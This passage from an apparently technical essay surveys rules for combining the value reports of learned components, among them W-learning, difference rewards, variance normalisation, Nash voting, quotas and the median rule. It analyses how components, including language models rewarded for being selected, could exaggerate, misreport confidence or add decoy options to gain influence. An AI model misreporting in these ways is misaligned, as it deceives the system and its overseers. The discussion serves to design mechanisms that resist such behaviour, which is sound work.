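In the three-component example, suppose an earlier action leads to the choice among x, y and z. With Q-learning, A's estimate for this choice is 10, based on the system taking x, while B's and C's estimates are 8 and 9, based on it taking z. These estimates sum to 27, but the best achievable total is 20. With a discount of 0.9, reaching the choice looks worth 24.3 when it is really worth 18, so the system would pass up an immediate total reward of 20 to get there. In general, the sum of the components' maximum values is at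 least as large as the maximum of their summed values, and it is larger whenever no single action is best for all of them.

*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) shows that this error can stop a system from acting at all. In the paper's simplest case, the system can stay put or achieve either of two modules' goals, and achieving a goal ends the episode. Suppose each goal is worth 1 and the discount is 0.9. Each module values staying put at 0.9, because its estimate assumes that the system will achieve that module's goal on the next step. The values for staying put sum to 1.8, while those for achieving either goal sum to 1, so the system stays put. The same calculation applies at every step, so neither module ever receives a reward.

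Laroche and colleagues call a state like this an attractor. Random tie-breaking doesn't help, because staying put has strictly the largest sum. The same thing happens in their example with three fruits, where a step towards one fruit leads away from the other two. At any discount factor above 0.5, the system walks into a wall indefinitely.

These inflated values leave both modules worse off, so they aren't strategic. They come from the illusion of control, which Sarsa removes. With Sarsa, if the system is about to pursue the first goal, the first module values a one-step delay at 0.9 and the second values it at 0. The sum of 0.9 is less than the 1 available immediately, so the system acts.

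The same change can make the whole system optimal. When every module uses the same next action, their targets add up to the total reward plus the discounted sum of their values for that action. If the system always takes the action with the largest sum, their combined target is the one a single Q-learner would use for the total reward. Laroche and colleagues use this argument to prove that such modules reach the best policy if each one sees the full state.

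That condition undermines the main reason for using modules, which is that each can ignore most of the state. AvoidWolf's state doesn't include the food, so it can't predict whether the rabbit is about to turn towards the food. A module with partial information has to average over situations in which the system behaves differently, and the proof no longer applies. *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* reports that a reduced state is sufficient in some problems, but not in general.

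Laroche and colleagues tested the practical effect in a maze game called Pac-Boy, with one module for each possible fruit location. A fruit was worth 1 point and contact with a ghost cost 10. With Q-learning modules and a discount of 0.9, the player went straight to the centre of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. With modules that instead evaluated the system's own next action, the player performed nearly as well as possible after ten rounds of training, even though each module had only partial information.

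Lowering the discount to 0.4 also stopped the Q-learning modules from getting stuck and led to nearly optimal play. But at that discount, a fruit five steps away is worth about 0.01, which is easily lost in noise. When the experimenters added noise to the rewards, the modules that evaluated the system's behaviour did better than the Q-learning modules with the low discount, even when the noise had a hundred times the variance.

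A third type of module assumed that all later actions would be random. This avoids attractors but makes danger look worse than it is, because a player moving at random near a ghost is often caught. The player rarely ate all the fruit. All three types learn from observed rewards but assign different values to the same move. A designer who finds inflated reports should therefore check which later actions the components assume before suspecting strategic exaggeration.

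### Bids based on measured losses

A component's influence can also depend on a measured quantity. *W-learning* (Humphrys, 1995) introduced a method of the same name in which each module proposes its preferred action with a weight W, and the system takes the action with the largest weight. The weight estimates how much the module loses when the system takes another module's action. Humphrys considered this a fair way to settle the competition because the module that would lose most tends to win.

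Suppose the system is in state s and obeys another module, after which module i receives reward r and observes the new state s′. Module i then moves its weight towards

Q(s, a) − (r + γ max Q(s′, b))

where a is the action it had proposed, γ is the discount, and the maximum is over all the actions b available in s′. The first term is what the module expected to receive if obeyed. The bracket is what it received, plus the best it can now expect. An inflated weight will therefore fall back to the size of the loss, provided the module keeps losing.

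The leading module's weight stays fixed because its loss is zero while the system obeys it. Updating would lower its weight until another module took over, and the lead would keep passing from one module to another. The correction therefore fails where it matters most, when a module leads because it exaggerated its weight. Humphrys's precaution of starting all the weights at zero or below would not stop a module that could raise its own weight later.

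In the running example, A proposes x, while B and C propose z. If z wins, A loses 10. If x wins, B loses 8 and C loses 7. A's potential loss is the largest, so the system takes x, although its total value is only 12. Action y would have kept every loss to 4 or less, but no module proposes it. The rule can therefore miss the best compromise even when the weights are perfectly accurate.

When modules share the same set of actions, they can compute their losses immediately instead of learning them. Humphrys calls this negotiated W-learning. A randomly chosen module starts as leader with a weight of zero. Every other module calculates how much higher its value is for its own preferred action than for the leader's. The module with the largest difference becomes leader if that difference exceeds the current leader's weight. This repeats until no module can displace the leader, which took 2.3 rounds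 on average with eight modules.

The house-robot test compared these rules with several alternatives. The robot scored 5 points for putting out a fire and 1 for picking up dirt, and lost points for getting in the family's way or leaving a stranger unwatched. The table gives the average scores and the number of values each method would have to store in a lookup table.

| Method | Points per 100 steps | Values to store |
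|---|---|---|
| Single Q-learner | 6.285 | 10,800,000 |
| Hand-written program | 8.612 | |
| W-learning, weights based on partial information | 13.446 | 1,600 |
| Learned switch between modules | 13.641 | 9,601,440 |
| W-learning, weights based on the full state | 14.871 | 9,601,440 |
| Highest Q-value wins (W=Q) | 15.313 | 1,440 |
| Negotiated W-learning | 18.212 | 1,440 |

Humphrys concluded that selfish modules are justified because they detect opportunities that a single global learner misses. But none of the modules could exaggerate, so the scores support only the use of honest competing modules.

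The comparison also favours the bidding rules. The single learner had to approximate more than ten million values with neural networks, and the learned switch had only five modules, each with a reward of 1. The bidding rules had eight modules, and a genetic algorithm tuned their rewards by trying many combinations, keeping the best and varying them. The table shows each rule's score with the best combination found.

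The tuning was necessary because larger rewards bring more influence, as they did for Humphrys's two predator-avoiding modules. Each module measures its losses correctly, but in units that somebody has to choose. In the best combination for negotiated W-learning, the reward for putting out a fire was 0.34 and the reward for identifying a person was 1.00. When the highest Q-value won, the best reward for putting out a fire was 1.00. The best reward size therefore depended on the rule for selecting the winner as well as on the importance of the task.

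The genetic algorithm scored each combination by the robot's overall performance. It gave a module large rewards only if that helped the robot as a whole, so overall performance shaped the modules' rewards through the tuning, even though no module received the overall score.

### Rewards that match the goal of the whole

Wolpert and Tumer propose changing the components' rewards. Components can work against the overall goal even when their separate rewards add up to it. Wolpert and Tumer give the example of a city where the goal is to minimise total travel time. That total is the sum of the drivers' individual travel times, yet drivers who each minimise their own time still cause traffic jams. Likewise, A's exaggeration raises its own reward by 4 but reduces the total reward by 8.

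The simplest remedy is to reward every component with the total. No component can then gain at the system's expense, but in a large system each has trouble learning because its own action has a small effect on the total, and the actions of all the others obscure that effect. Wolpert and Tumer describe this as a signal-to-noise problem.

Difference rewards reduce the noise. Let G be the performance of the whole system. A difference reward has the form

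G(all components' moves) − D(the other components' moves)

in which D can be any quantity that the component itself cannot affect. If the component changes its move, D stays the same, so its reward changes by exactly as much as G does. Whatever benefits the component therefore benefits the system to the same extent. A good choice of D also cancels much of the variation that the other components cause. One version sets D to the performance the system would have had if the component had made some fixed default move. Another uses the average performance over all the moves the component could have made.

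A component that reports values acts by choosing what to report. Let G be the total true value of the chosen action, and let the default report be zero for every action. If A gives the default report, the system picks z, worth 17. If A reports honestly, the system picks y, worth 20, and A receives 20 − 17 = 3. If A multiplies its report by 4, the system picks x, worth 12, and A receives 12 − 17 = −5. For B, the default report leads to y, so B receives 0 for reporting honestly and −3 for the misreport (0, 0, 10). Neither component gains from the misreports that were profitable before.

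The choice of reward can greatly affect how well components learn. In *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, Tumer and Wolpert gave each of 100 faulty measuring devices a learner that decided whether to include the device in a group, with the aim that the group's errors would cancel out. Learners rewarded with the group's result did worse than a simple search that kept random changes when they helped. Learners with a difference reward based on average performance did best, and with 1,000 devices they outperformed the search by a factor of about twenty.

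Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari, in *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, found a similar gap when 20 learners each placed one item in a bin and the system had to use as few bins as possible. With difference rewards, 72% of runs came within one bin of the best result, compared with none with the shared reward. Both experiments studied learning to act well rather than honesty, but they show that a designer can remove the conflict of interest without making the components' task too hard.

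Difference rewards guarantee only that no component gains by a change that harms the whole. The components may still settle on a poor result that none of them can improve alone. Suppose reports must lie between 0 and 10, and all three components report (0, 0, 10), giving z a total of 30. If one component switches its 10 points to y, z still wins 20 to 10, so no component can gain by changing its report alone. To reach the better outcome, at least two would have to raise their reports for y.

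The designer must also be able to measure G and work out what would have happened under the default move. Neither is difficult in a simulation with known rules. A robot in the field usually has to estimate what the default move would have led to, and components that serve different people may have no agreed G. When G is available, the method is closely related to the Groves mechanism in economics, which also ties each participant's payoff to its effect on the total. Proposals to charge components for influence use the Groves mechanism too.

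Shtossel and Kaminka (2026), in *Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms*, combined difference rewards with modular control. Their simulated robots collected objects and had to avoid collisions. Each robot had eight learners, one for each direction its sensors faced, and a fixed procedure merged their eight preferred directions into one. A difference reward aligned each robot with the swarm, and all eight of its learners received that same reward, so their incentives did not conflict. With only eight learners, the signal-to-noise problem appears to have been manageable. In an arena with a central base, the robots performed about as well as a standard collision-avoidance program, while distinguishing 16 states instead of the 256 that a single learner would need.

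When Shtossel and Kaminka replaced the difference reward with one based on each robot's own productive time, the modular robots did as well as before, while robots with a single full-state learner did much worse. Shtossel and Kaminka have no explanation for this result. It is weak evidence that modular systems tolerate selfish rewards, because although the robots now competed with one another, the learners inside each robot still shared a reward and so had no new reason to outbid each other.

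### Own rewards and selection for influence

The case for treating a component's reports as measurements is strong if the component learns by regression, predicts what the whole system will do, and keeps seeing the results of actions it rates poorly. The case fails if the component's reports change in the direction that raises its own reward, unless that reward is aligned with the whole system's. A's gradient for x was positive even when its report was exactly right. The same problem arises for a language model if training rewards it whenever a coordinator selects its answer. The model's confidence may be well calibrated at first, but the updates strengthen any statement that makes selection more likely.

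Regression also doesn't prevent selection between components from favouring larger reports. Suppose a designer trains several versions of A that differ only in the size of their rewards, and keeps the version that most often gets its favourite action. Each version reports accurately in its own units. The version with rewards four times as large reports (40, 24, 0) and gets x, while the original gets y, so the designer keeps the version with the larger numbers. Repeating this would produce ever larger reports, even though every version learned purely by prediction.

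Selection for accuracy can have a similar effect. Suppose z always gives A a return of 0, while y gives it 0 or 12 with equal chance. An honest A predicts 6 for y, the system chooses y, and A's squared error is 36 every time. If A reports 0 for y, the system chooses z, and A's prediction for z is always right. Even if the system still tried y on one step in twenty, A's average squared error would be only 3.6. Selecting for the lowest error would therefore favour the version of A that understates y. Ordinary regression doesn't produce this understatement, because its updates take the chosen action as given, but a process that compares whole components by their average error can.

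Humphrys imagined extending selection to an "ecosystem" of goals inside a robot, where new modules would arrive, compete and perhaps die out. The genetic search in the house-robot experiment rewarded modules for what they added to the robot's overall score. If survival depended instead on how often the robot obeyed a module, the modules with the largest rewards would have the advantage, regardless of how accurate their predictions were. Rescaling every module's values to a common spread would remove that particular advantage.

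## The view that each component should get equal weight

Proponents of equal weight object that, under the sum rule, components with larger numbers have more influence, whether the numbers are large because of an arbitrary choice of units or because the component exaggerates. They want the designer to decide how much each component counts, regardless of the size of its numbers. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) call this the principle of proportional say, which holds that a component's influence should depend only on its assigned weight. Equal weights are the simplest case.

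Ecoffet and Lehman's components stand for ethical theories. A designer who is unsure which theory is right gives each one a credence, a probability that it is correct, and uses these credences as weights. In the experiments, utilitarianism counts everyone who comes to harm, while deontology counts only the harm that the agent causes. The two theories' scores have no common unit. Scoring the harm to a bystander at −10 instead of −1 leaves deontology's preferences unchanged, but it strongly affected the decisions of a rule that added the weighted scores.

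The experiments use versions of the trolley problem on a small grid. A runaway trolley is heading for X people, and the agent can step on a switch that diverts it towards someone else. Two of the versions have a third option.

| Version | Theory | Do nothing | Divert the trolley | Third option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | Utilitarianism | −X | −1 | |
| Classic | Deontology | 0 | −1 | |
| Double | Utilitarianism | −X | −2 | −1 (push a large man onto the track) |
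| Double | Deontology | 0 | −1 | −4 |
| Doomsday | Utilitarianism | −X | −1 | −300 (harm a great many people) |
| Doomsday | Deontology | 0 | −1 | −10 |

### Voting with a fixed budget

Ecoffet and Lehman's first rule, Nash voting, lets each component choose its own report. Every voter begins an episode with the same budget. At each step, it gives every available action a number, positive to support the action or negative to oppose it. The rule multiplies each voter's numbers by its credence and takes the action with the largest total. It then subtracts the size of each vote from the voter's budget, so a vote of −3 uses as much of the budget as a vote of 3. If a voter's votes exceed its remaining budget, the rule scales them down to fit, and the voter cannot vote after that step for the rest of the episode.

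Each voter is a neural network that takes as input the situation, the credences and its remaining budget. It learns by reinforcement learning to maximise its own theory's total value while the other voter does the same. The training aims at a Nash equilibrium, a set of reports in which no voter can gain by changing only its own. The training doesn't reward accurate reporting, and budget left over at the end has no value to a voter.

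In the classic problem, both voters learned to put all their voting power behind their favourite action, so the action favoured by the theory with the higher credence always won, whether there was one person on the track or ten. In the double problem, diverting the trolley is the natural compromise. With X at 10 and equal credences, its values add up to −3, compared with −5 for pushing the man and −10 for doing nothing. Apart from minor artefacts, Nash voting never chose to divert the trolley.

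Simple arithmetic explains both results. Suppose there is a single vote between two theories with credences of 0.55 and 0.45, and each has a budget of 1. If the larger theory puts its whole budget on its favourite action, that action gets 0.55. The smaller theory can add at most 0.45 to a rival or take 0.45 away from the favourite, which isn't enough either way. The larger theory therefore never has to compromise, and its votes don't indicate how strong its preferences are.

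Two changes made the voters less extreme. In one experiment, the agent faced two trolley problems in a row, and the voters had a single budget for both. They did not know the value of X in the second problem when they voted on the first, so they saved some of their budget if the first problem had low stakes. X therefore had some effect on the first decision. In the other experiment, the voters trained on the double problem without knowing whether their opponent's goal was utilitarianism, deontology, or an altered deontology that objects more to diverting the trolley than to pushing the man. When utilitarianism later faced ordinary deontology, the system sometimes chose the compromise.

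Ecoffet and Lehman conclude that the voters fail to compromise partly because they can predict their opponents too well. This would make no difference in a single vote, where the larger theory wins by spending everything, whoever its opponent is. But on the grid the agent needs several moves to reach the switch or the man, so a voter that can predict its opponent can probably time its spending better.

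The result about unknown opponents is less secure than the others. Ecoffet and Lehman ran each experiment once, and in this one the voters' behaviour kept changing during training. In such cases they chose the stage of training that they judged best represented the equilibrium. When they combined the double problem with two rounds of voting, training never settled, and they could not tell whether a stable equilibrium existed.

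Ecoffet and Lehman also tried charging voters the square of each vote, a rule economists generally prefer. Some compromises then appeared when the credences were nearly equal, but they attribute these to unstable training. The squared cost may also contribute. In a single vote among three actions, it makes it harder for the theory with more credence to defend its favourite against two rivals at once, so that theory needs about 54% of the credence to be sure of winning.

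### Putting the values on a common scale

Ecoffet and Lehman blame both failures on tactical voting, and their second rule, variance voting, prevents it by taking the choice of votes away from the components. The designer reads each theory's Q-values, which the system learns with Sarsa, and converts them into votes by a fixed formula. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be theory i's value for action a in state s, and let μᵢ(s) be the average of its values over the k actions available there. The theory's variance is

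σᵢ² = the average over states of (1/k) Σₐ (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s))²

The system takes the action with the largest value of

Σᵢ Cᵢ (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / √(σᵢ² + ε)

where Cᵢ is the theory's credence and ε is a tiny constant that avoids division by zero if a theory is always indifferent. Multiplying all of a theory's values by 10 also multiplies σᵢ by 10, so its votes stay the same.

Variance voting is what Nash voting would become if voters could not distort the shape of their preferences, the squares of their votes counted against their budgets, and the sequence of states were fixed. Each voter would have to keep its votes in the same proportions as its Q-values, so it could choose only a constant to subtract and a number to divide by. Subtracting a constant does not affect which action wins, so the voter would subtract the mean, which uses the least of its budget. It would then make its votes as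 large as the budget allows by dividing by the standard deviation σᵢ.

In the experiments, variance voting produced the compromise when the credences were similar, and its results depended on the stakes even in one-off decisions. In a simplified calculation that treats each classic problem as one decision and spreads X evenly from 1 to 10, utilitarianism's average variance is 6.75 and deontology's is 0.25. The system then diverts the trolley if its credence in utilitarianism is above about 84% when X is 2, 57% when X is 5, and 37% when X is 10.

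This sensitivity to stakes depends on averaging the variance over many situations. If the rule rescaled each decision separately, both theories' values would always become 1 and −1, and the threshold would be 50% for every X. Partly for this reason, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer scaling across all the decisions a person might face in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. They also prove that separate scaling can produce cycles, in which the rule ranks one option above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first.

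Averaging has a drawback in a learning system, because the variances depend on which states the system visits. Ecoffet and Lehman construct an example with two equally weighted theories in which the system can never settle on an opening action. Each opening action leads to a state that raises the variance of the theory that favoured it. That theory's votes then shrink, and the system switches to the other action, which raises the other theory's variance and makes the system switch back. The problem did not prevent learning in any of their experiments.

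An older way to rescale is to give every component the same range, from 0 to 1. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed a version of this for moral theories. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors argue that it favours theories that sort nearly all options into two levels. They imagine Sophie, who has 99% credence in a utilitarianism whose worst outcome is ten billion lives of agony, and 1% credence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer is at the door, and a lie would save her family. After range normalisation, the lie is as bad for the second theory as the ten billion lives of agony are for the first, so Sophie should tell the truth, even if her credence in the second theory were only 0.000001%.

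Variance normalisation reduces the influence of such two-level theories, because placing many options at the extremes increases the variance. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors give two formal arguments for variance normalisation. The first measures a theory's influence by how far its values are from complete indifference. Ordinary geometric distance gives the standard deviation, but if distance meant the largest single difference, the same argument would favour the range. The second requires that a small increase in credence in any theory improve the decision by the same amount, as measured by that theory. They tentatively conclude that variance is the best statistic to equalise.

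They also consider the objection that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. If a theory implies that little is at stake, perhaps the rule should represent the theory that way. The objection has more force when a designer deliberately chose the sizes of the modules' rewards, as Humphrys did for the house robot. Rescaling would then discard information the designer meant the system to use.

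### An option that nobody wants

The doomsday problem shows that rescaling can change a decision even when every report is honest. Both theories rate doomsday far below the other two options, so including it should not affect the decision. For a single state with X at 5 and no doomsday option, each theory's values rescale to 1 and −1, and the system diverts the trolley if utilitarianism has more than 50% of the credence.

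With doomsday on the menu, utilitarianism's values are −5, −1 and −300, which have a standard deviation of about 140. The difference of 4 between diverting the trolley and doing nothing shrinks to 0.0286. Deontology's values are 0, −1 and −10, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, so its difference of 1 shrinks only to 0.222. To divert the trolley, the system now needs

0.0286 × C > 0.222 × (1 − C)

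where C is utilitarianism's credence. The threshold rises to about 89%. Utilitarianism in effect uses up most of its voting power on opposing an option that was never going to win.

The trained system showed the same shift. When doomsday was available, it did nothing in many cases where it had previously diverted the trolley. Nash voting was unaffected. Removing options that every theory rejects would solve this case, but Ecoffet and Lehman point out that the problem would return if a third theory, even one with a tiny credence, favored doomsday.

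### How a component could exploit rescaling

In the running example, A made x win under the sum rule by multiplying its report by 4. Rescaling cancels that multiplication, and no other report from A can make x win under either range or variance normalisation. The next table gives the rescaled totals with equal weights.

| | x | y | z | Chosen action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range, all honest | 1.00 | 2.19 | 2.00 | y |
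| Range, B reports (0, 0, 10) | 1.00 | 1.31 | 2.00 | z |
| Variance, all honest | −1.63 | 1.06 | 0.56 | y |
| Variance, B reports (0, 0, 10) | −0.93 | −0.21 | 1.14 | z |
| Variance, all honest, with w added | −0.74 | 2.15 | 2.47 | z |

B can still gain by changing the relative sizes of the numbers it reports. It does not need to report (0, 0, 10). Under either method, lowering its number for y from 7 to 5 is enough to make z win, although the same change would have failed under the plain sum. A could make y win again by claiming to value it as highly as x, but this would not work if B had reported (0, 0, 10). Components therefore still have an incentive to exaggerate, and one that expects others to exaggerate has a reason to do so first.

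B's misreport does less damage, however, lowering the total true value from 20 to 17, whereas A's multiplication lowered it to 12. Range normalisation limits the gap that a component can report between any two actions to 1, however many actions there are. Variance normalisation allows a gap of up to √(2k) with k actions, which a component reaches by putting its favourite at the top, the main rival at the bottom and everything else exactly halfway between. The limit is about 2.4 with 3 actions and about 14 with 100. An honest component whose 100 values are evenly spaced has a gap of only about 3.4 between its best and worst actions, so one exaggerating component could outweigh four honest ones in a contest between two actions.

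Variance normalisation across states also lets a component gain influence by misreporting only in states where its report makes no difference. Suppose there are eight equally common states, including the one in the running example, and each component's values have the same variance in all eight. Suppose also that B's report makes no difference in the other seven, perhaps because all three components agree there. If B reports its exact values in the running example's state but claims to be indifferent in the other seven, its average variance falls to an eighth and its votes in the running example's state grow by a factor of √8, or about 2.83. A factor of 2.78 is enough to make z win.

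The last row of the table is a version of the doomsday problem. It adds an action w that is worth −20 to A, −1 to B and 1 to C. All three components rank w last, but adding it makes z win instead of y because it greatly increases A's variance. Range normalisation gives the same result. B and C would therefore benefit from adding w to the menu even if every component then reported honestly. The simulated rabbit's modules cannot do this because its four moves are fixed. A language model that proposes one of the candidate answers controls part of the menu, so it might gain by proposing a bad answer that a rival rates especially low.

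A component that influences the system's behaviour might also steer it into states that increase a rival's variance. Ecoffet and Lehman raise a similar worry about Nash voting, where a voter might create high-stakes situations so that the others use up their budgets. They did not test whether this happens.

Equal weight also depends on what counts as one component. Suppose deontology has a credence of 40% and utilitarianism 60%, each theory's budget equals its credence, and casting n votes uses n² of the budget. Deontology can cast √0.4, or 0.63, votes, and utilitarianism 0.77. If the designer splits deontology into two variants with 20% each, the variants can cast 0.45 votes each, or 0.89 together, and deontology wins even though its recommendations haven't changed. Ecoffet and Lehman avoid this by giving every theory the same budget and multiplying its votes by its credence. But in a system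 that gives every component a weight of one, adding a copy of a component doubles its influence.

### The reply that theories do not lie

Supporters of variance voting can answer that these manipulations require a component that chooses what to report. Ecoffet and Lehman observe that it is hard to find out what people really want, but more straightforward to compute the preferences of a theory that a learning system represents. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors assume that the strengths of each theory's preferences are known. An ethical theory has no stake in the outcome, so nobody misreports its preferences to help it win.

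The reply works if the designer reads Q-values that the system has learned by prediction. But then the training method prevents exaggeration, and rescaling only puts the Q-values in common units. The reply does not work for Ecoffet and Lehman's own Nash voters, which also stood for theories. They voted tactically because their training rewarded them for good outcomes and let them choose their votes. The reply also fails for a language model that has information about how the system will use its stated confidence.

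Others who have worked on normalisation do treat misreporting as a problem. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an essay describing joint work with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, notes that a Pareto-optimal normalisation cannot be immune to lying unless it has a dictator. *Best utility normalisation method to date?* lists an incentive to submit one's true utility function among the desirable properties a method may or may not have.

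Misreporting matters more when combining theories involves bargaining. In 2009 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed that a person who is unsure about ethics should imagine a parliament. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* describes a parliament in which each ethical theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain before they vote. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) favours a version based on proportional chances voting, in which each option's probability of winning equals its share of the votes. This prevents a slim majority from imposing its favourite, which it could do under Nash voting.

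If A, B and C each had one delegate and voted without bargaining, this would be a random dictatorship, and all three would prefer y to its lottery between x and z. Bargaining can therefore produce the compromise that Nash voting did not, but it also gives the delegates a new reason to misreport. C's true value for y is 7, slightly more than the 6.7 it expects from the lottery. If C claims that y is worth only 6, the others have to offer it at least a 22% chance of z to get its agreement. C's true expected value then rises to about 7.4, while A's falls from 6 to 4.7, which is still better than the lottery.

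Lotteries also give some power to theories with very low credence. Ecoffet and Lehman imagine a theory with a credence of 0.1% under which the internet should be shut down forever. If the system drew a theory at random at every step, it would have about a 63% chance of shutting down the internet within 1,000 steps. They consider drawing once for the whole policy instead, but different developers would deploy many agents, each with its own draw.

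Some decisions can be divided, so the components don't have to compete over a single choice. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, by Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, discusses splitting charitable donations among the causes that different moral theories recommend, in proportion to one's credence in each theory. Under a fixed split, overstating the importance of a cause doesn't increase its share. A system that has to take a single action can't use this method.

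### Budgets across many decisions

Economists have studied a different way to limit exaggeration without payments, in which the designer restricts how often a participant may make a strong claim instead of rescaling each report. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, give an example with two people who must choose between two options. Each person prefers one option either strongly (by 2) or weakly (by 1), and the four combinations of option and strength are equally likely. In a quarter of cases, they disagree and one cares more than the other. The person who cares more should then prevail, but if the designer simply asked how strongly they felt, both would always answer "strongly". Without payments, the best the pair can do is to vote and toss a coin when they disagree.

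With two such decisions, the designer can ask each person which one matters more to them. Claiming a strong preference on one decision then means giving up that claim on the other. With many decisions, the designer can require each person to report each type of preference as often as it is expected to occur, here a quarter of the time. Jackson and Sonnenschein proved that as the number of decisions grows, the outcomes approach those the designer would choose with full information. Participants who lie only as often as the quota forces them to can also be nearly sure of their target payoff, whatever the others do.

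The same idea would deter B from misreporting in the running example. Suppose B's true values are (0, 7, 8) in half of the decisions and (0, 1, 8) in the other half, while A and C have the same values as before. If B reports truthfully, the sum rule picks y in the first kind of decision and z in the second, which gives B 7 + 8 = 15 for one of each. A quota requires B to make each report half of the time. If B reports (0, 1, 8) in the first kind to get z, it has to report (0, 7, 8) in the second kind, where it gets y. Its total is then 8 + 1 = 9, which is 6 less than it gets by reporting truthfully. Without a quota, B could report (0, 1, 8) every time and get 16.

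The theorem has demanding conditions. The decisions must be independent copies of the same problem, the designer must know how often each type of preference occurs, and each participant's total payoff must be the sum of its payoffs from the separate decisions. The designer's target outcome must also be Pareto optimal in expected payoffs. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, later had to loosen one of the bounds, but the share of false reports still falls towards zero.

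In *Quota Mechanisms*, Ball and Kattwinkel (2023) calculate how far the results of a quota can be from the ideal when the number of decisions is finite. If a doctor has to follow a quota when prescribing one of three drugs to each of 200 patients, the expected share who get the wrong drug is at most 10%. No other method without payments offers a better guarantee. Some of the errors come from what they call a "cascade of lies". A participant with one more strong preference than its quota allows may report the extra one as medium. It then has one medium preference too many, so it reports one of those as weak. Ball and Kattwinkel also show that a small mistake in the quota does limited harm. With many patients, underestimating the need for one drug by 1 percentage point leads to the wrong prescription for fewer than 2% of them.

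Ball and Kattwinkel cite a proof by Rafael Hortala-Vallve that, without payments, no rule that makes real use of the strength of preferences can make exact honesty the best policy whatever the others' preferences are. The proof covers any finite number of decisions between two options.

Other schemes give participants a limited number of votes and let them decide where to use them. In Casella (2005), *Storable votes*, each committee member receives one vote per meeting and may save it for later. With two members and two meetings, each member's best strategy is to vote at the first meeting only if they care more than average about the decision. If all strengths of preference are equally likely and the second meeting counts as much as the first, Casella's formula implies that the expected benefit of having a vote is an eighth higher than under ordinary voting. With more members, storing votes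 usually helps but can make things worse. With only one meeting, the scheme is the same as ordinary voting because there is no later meeting to save a vote for. Ecoffet and Lehman's voters likewise took account of the stakes only when a second trolley problem was coming.

People seem to manage such budgets reasonably well. *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes* (Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, 2006) found that laboratory subjects cast more votes when they cared more. They did not follow the equilibrium strategy, but the benefits were still close to the theoretical prediction. *Storable Votes and Agenda Order Control* (2011) tested whether a chair could exploit control over the order of the decisions, and found that it made practically no difference to the payoffs. This was partly because the subjects had trouble finding the more sophisticated strategies, which components that train for millions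 of steps might find.

Under quadratic voting, casting v votes costs v², so each further vote costs more than the last. Suppose a voter gains u if its side wins and each vote raises the chance of winning by p. It will buy votes until the benefit of one more, pu, equals the extra cost, 2v, so it buys pu/2 votes. If p is the same for everyone, votes are proportional to true values. *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl, 2014) shows that p differs slightly between voters in equilibrium, but that the outcome still approaches the efficient one as the number of voters grows. A system with three components is far from that limit.

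In the original scheme, voters pay with money they could have spent on something else. Georgescu, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting*, analyse a version with a fixed number of credits that have no other use. In a single decision between two options, every voter spends all its credits on its side, however little it cares, so the result is a majority vote. If the credits have to last for many decisions and p is the same in each, a voter does best to spread its votes in proportion to what it has at stake in each decision. Under Ecoffet and Lehman's main rule, where a vote costs its absolute size, the voter would instead spend its whole budget on the decision where it has the most at stake. Squared costs should therefore reveal more about preferences, although they made Ecoffet and Lehman's training less stable.

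Fixed credits don't remove every reason to vote strategically. Georgescu and colleagues show that when there are more than two options, a voter may gain by supporting another option more strongly than its favourite. Groups can also use fewer credits by splitting votes among their members, and duplicate components could do the same. For example, one voter uses 16 credits to cast 4 votes, while two voters who cast 2 each use only 8 in total.

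A designer using quotas in a learned system would need to know how often each component really has strong preferences. One could estimate this from a copy of the component trained only for accuracy, but then it would be simpler to use the copy's reports. Successive decisions are also rarely independent. If the rabbit is next to the wolf now, it will probably be near the wolf on the next step, so avoiding the wolf may be urgent several times in a row. A strict quota would force AvoidWolf to understate the urgency on some of those steps. *Prior-Free Delegation* (2026) studies the related problem of how much freedom to give a better-informed agent over several decisions. It finds that a designer who knows nothing about how the decisions are related and wants a guarantee that holds in every case gains nothing by linking them.

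## The view that the rule should make overstatement useless

Quotas and vote budgets discourage exaggeration by linking many decisions, so that a component that exaggerates in one has less influence over others. Proponents of this view want protection within a single decision, so they choose a combination rule that uses only the parts of a report that a component cannot gain by distorting, such as the setting it scores highest or which of two actions it ranks higher. A component can still inflate its numbers, but this does not change the outcome.

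Suppose three components must choose one number from 0 to 10, such as a speed. Their ideal values are 2, 6 and 8, and an outcome is better for a component the closer it is to that component's ideal. If the rule takes the mean, honest reports give 5.33. The third component can raise this to 6 by reporting 10. If the first then reports 0, the mean falls back to 5.33, and the second can restore it to 6 by reporting 8. The reports 0, 8 and 10 are a Nash equilibrium. A lower number would be better for the first component and a higher one for the third, but neither can make its report more extreme, and the second already has its ideal outcome. If the scale had no ends, the components would keep making their reports more extreme forever.

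The median is the middle report when the reports are in order, and here it starts at 6. If the first component reports any other number below 6, the median stays at 6. If it reports a number above 6, the median rises, moving further from that component's ideal of 2. The same reasoning applies in reverse to the third component, and the second already has its ideal. Honest reporting is therefore a dominant strategy. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example with people who rate a chatbot's answer. Two of them give it 6, and the third thinks it deserves 3. If the third person reports 0 instead, the mean falls from 5 to 4, but the median stays at 6.

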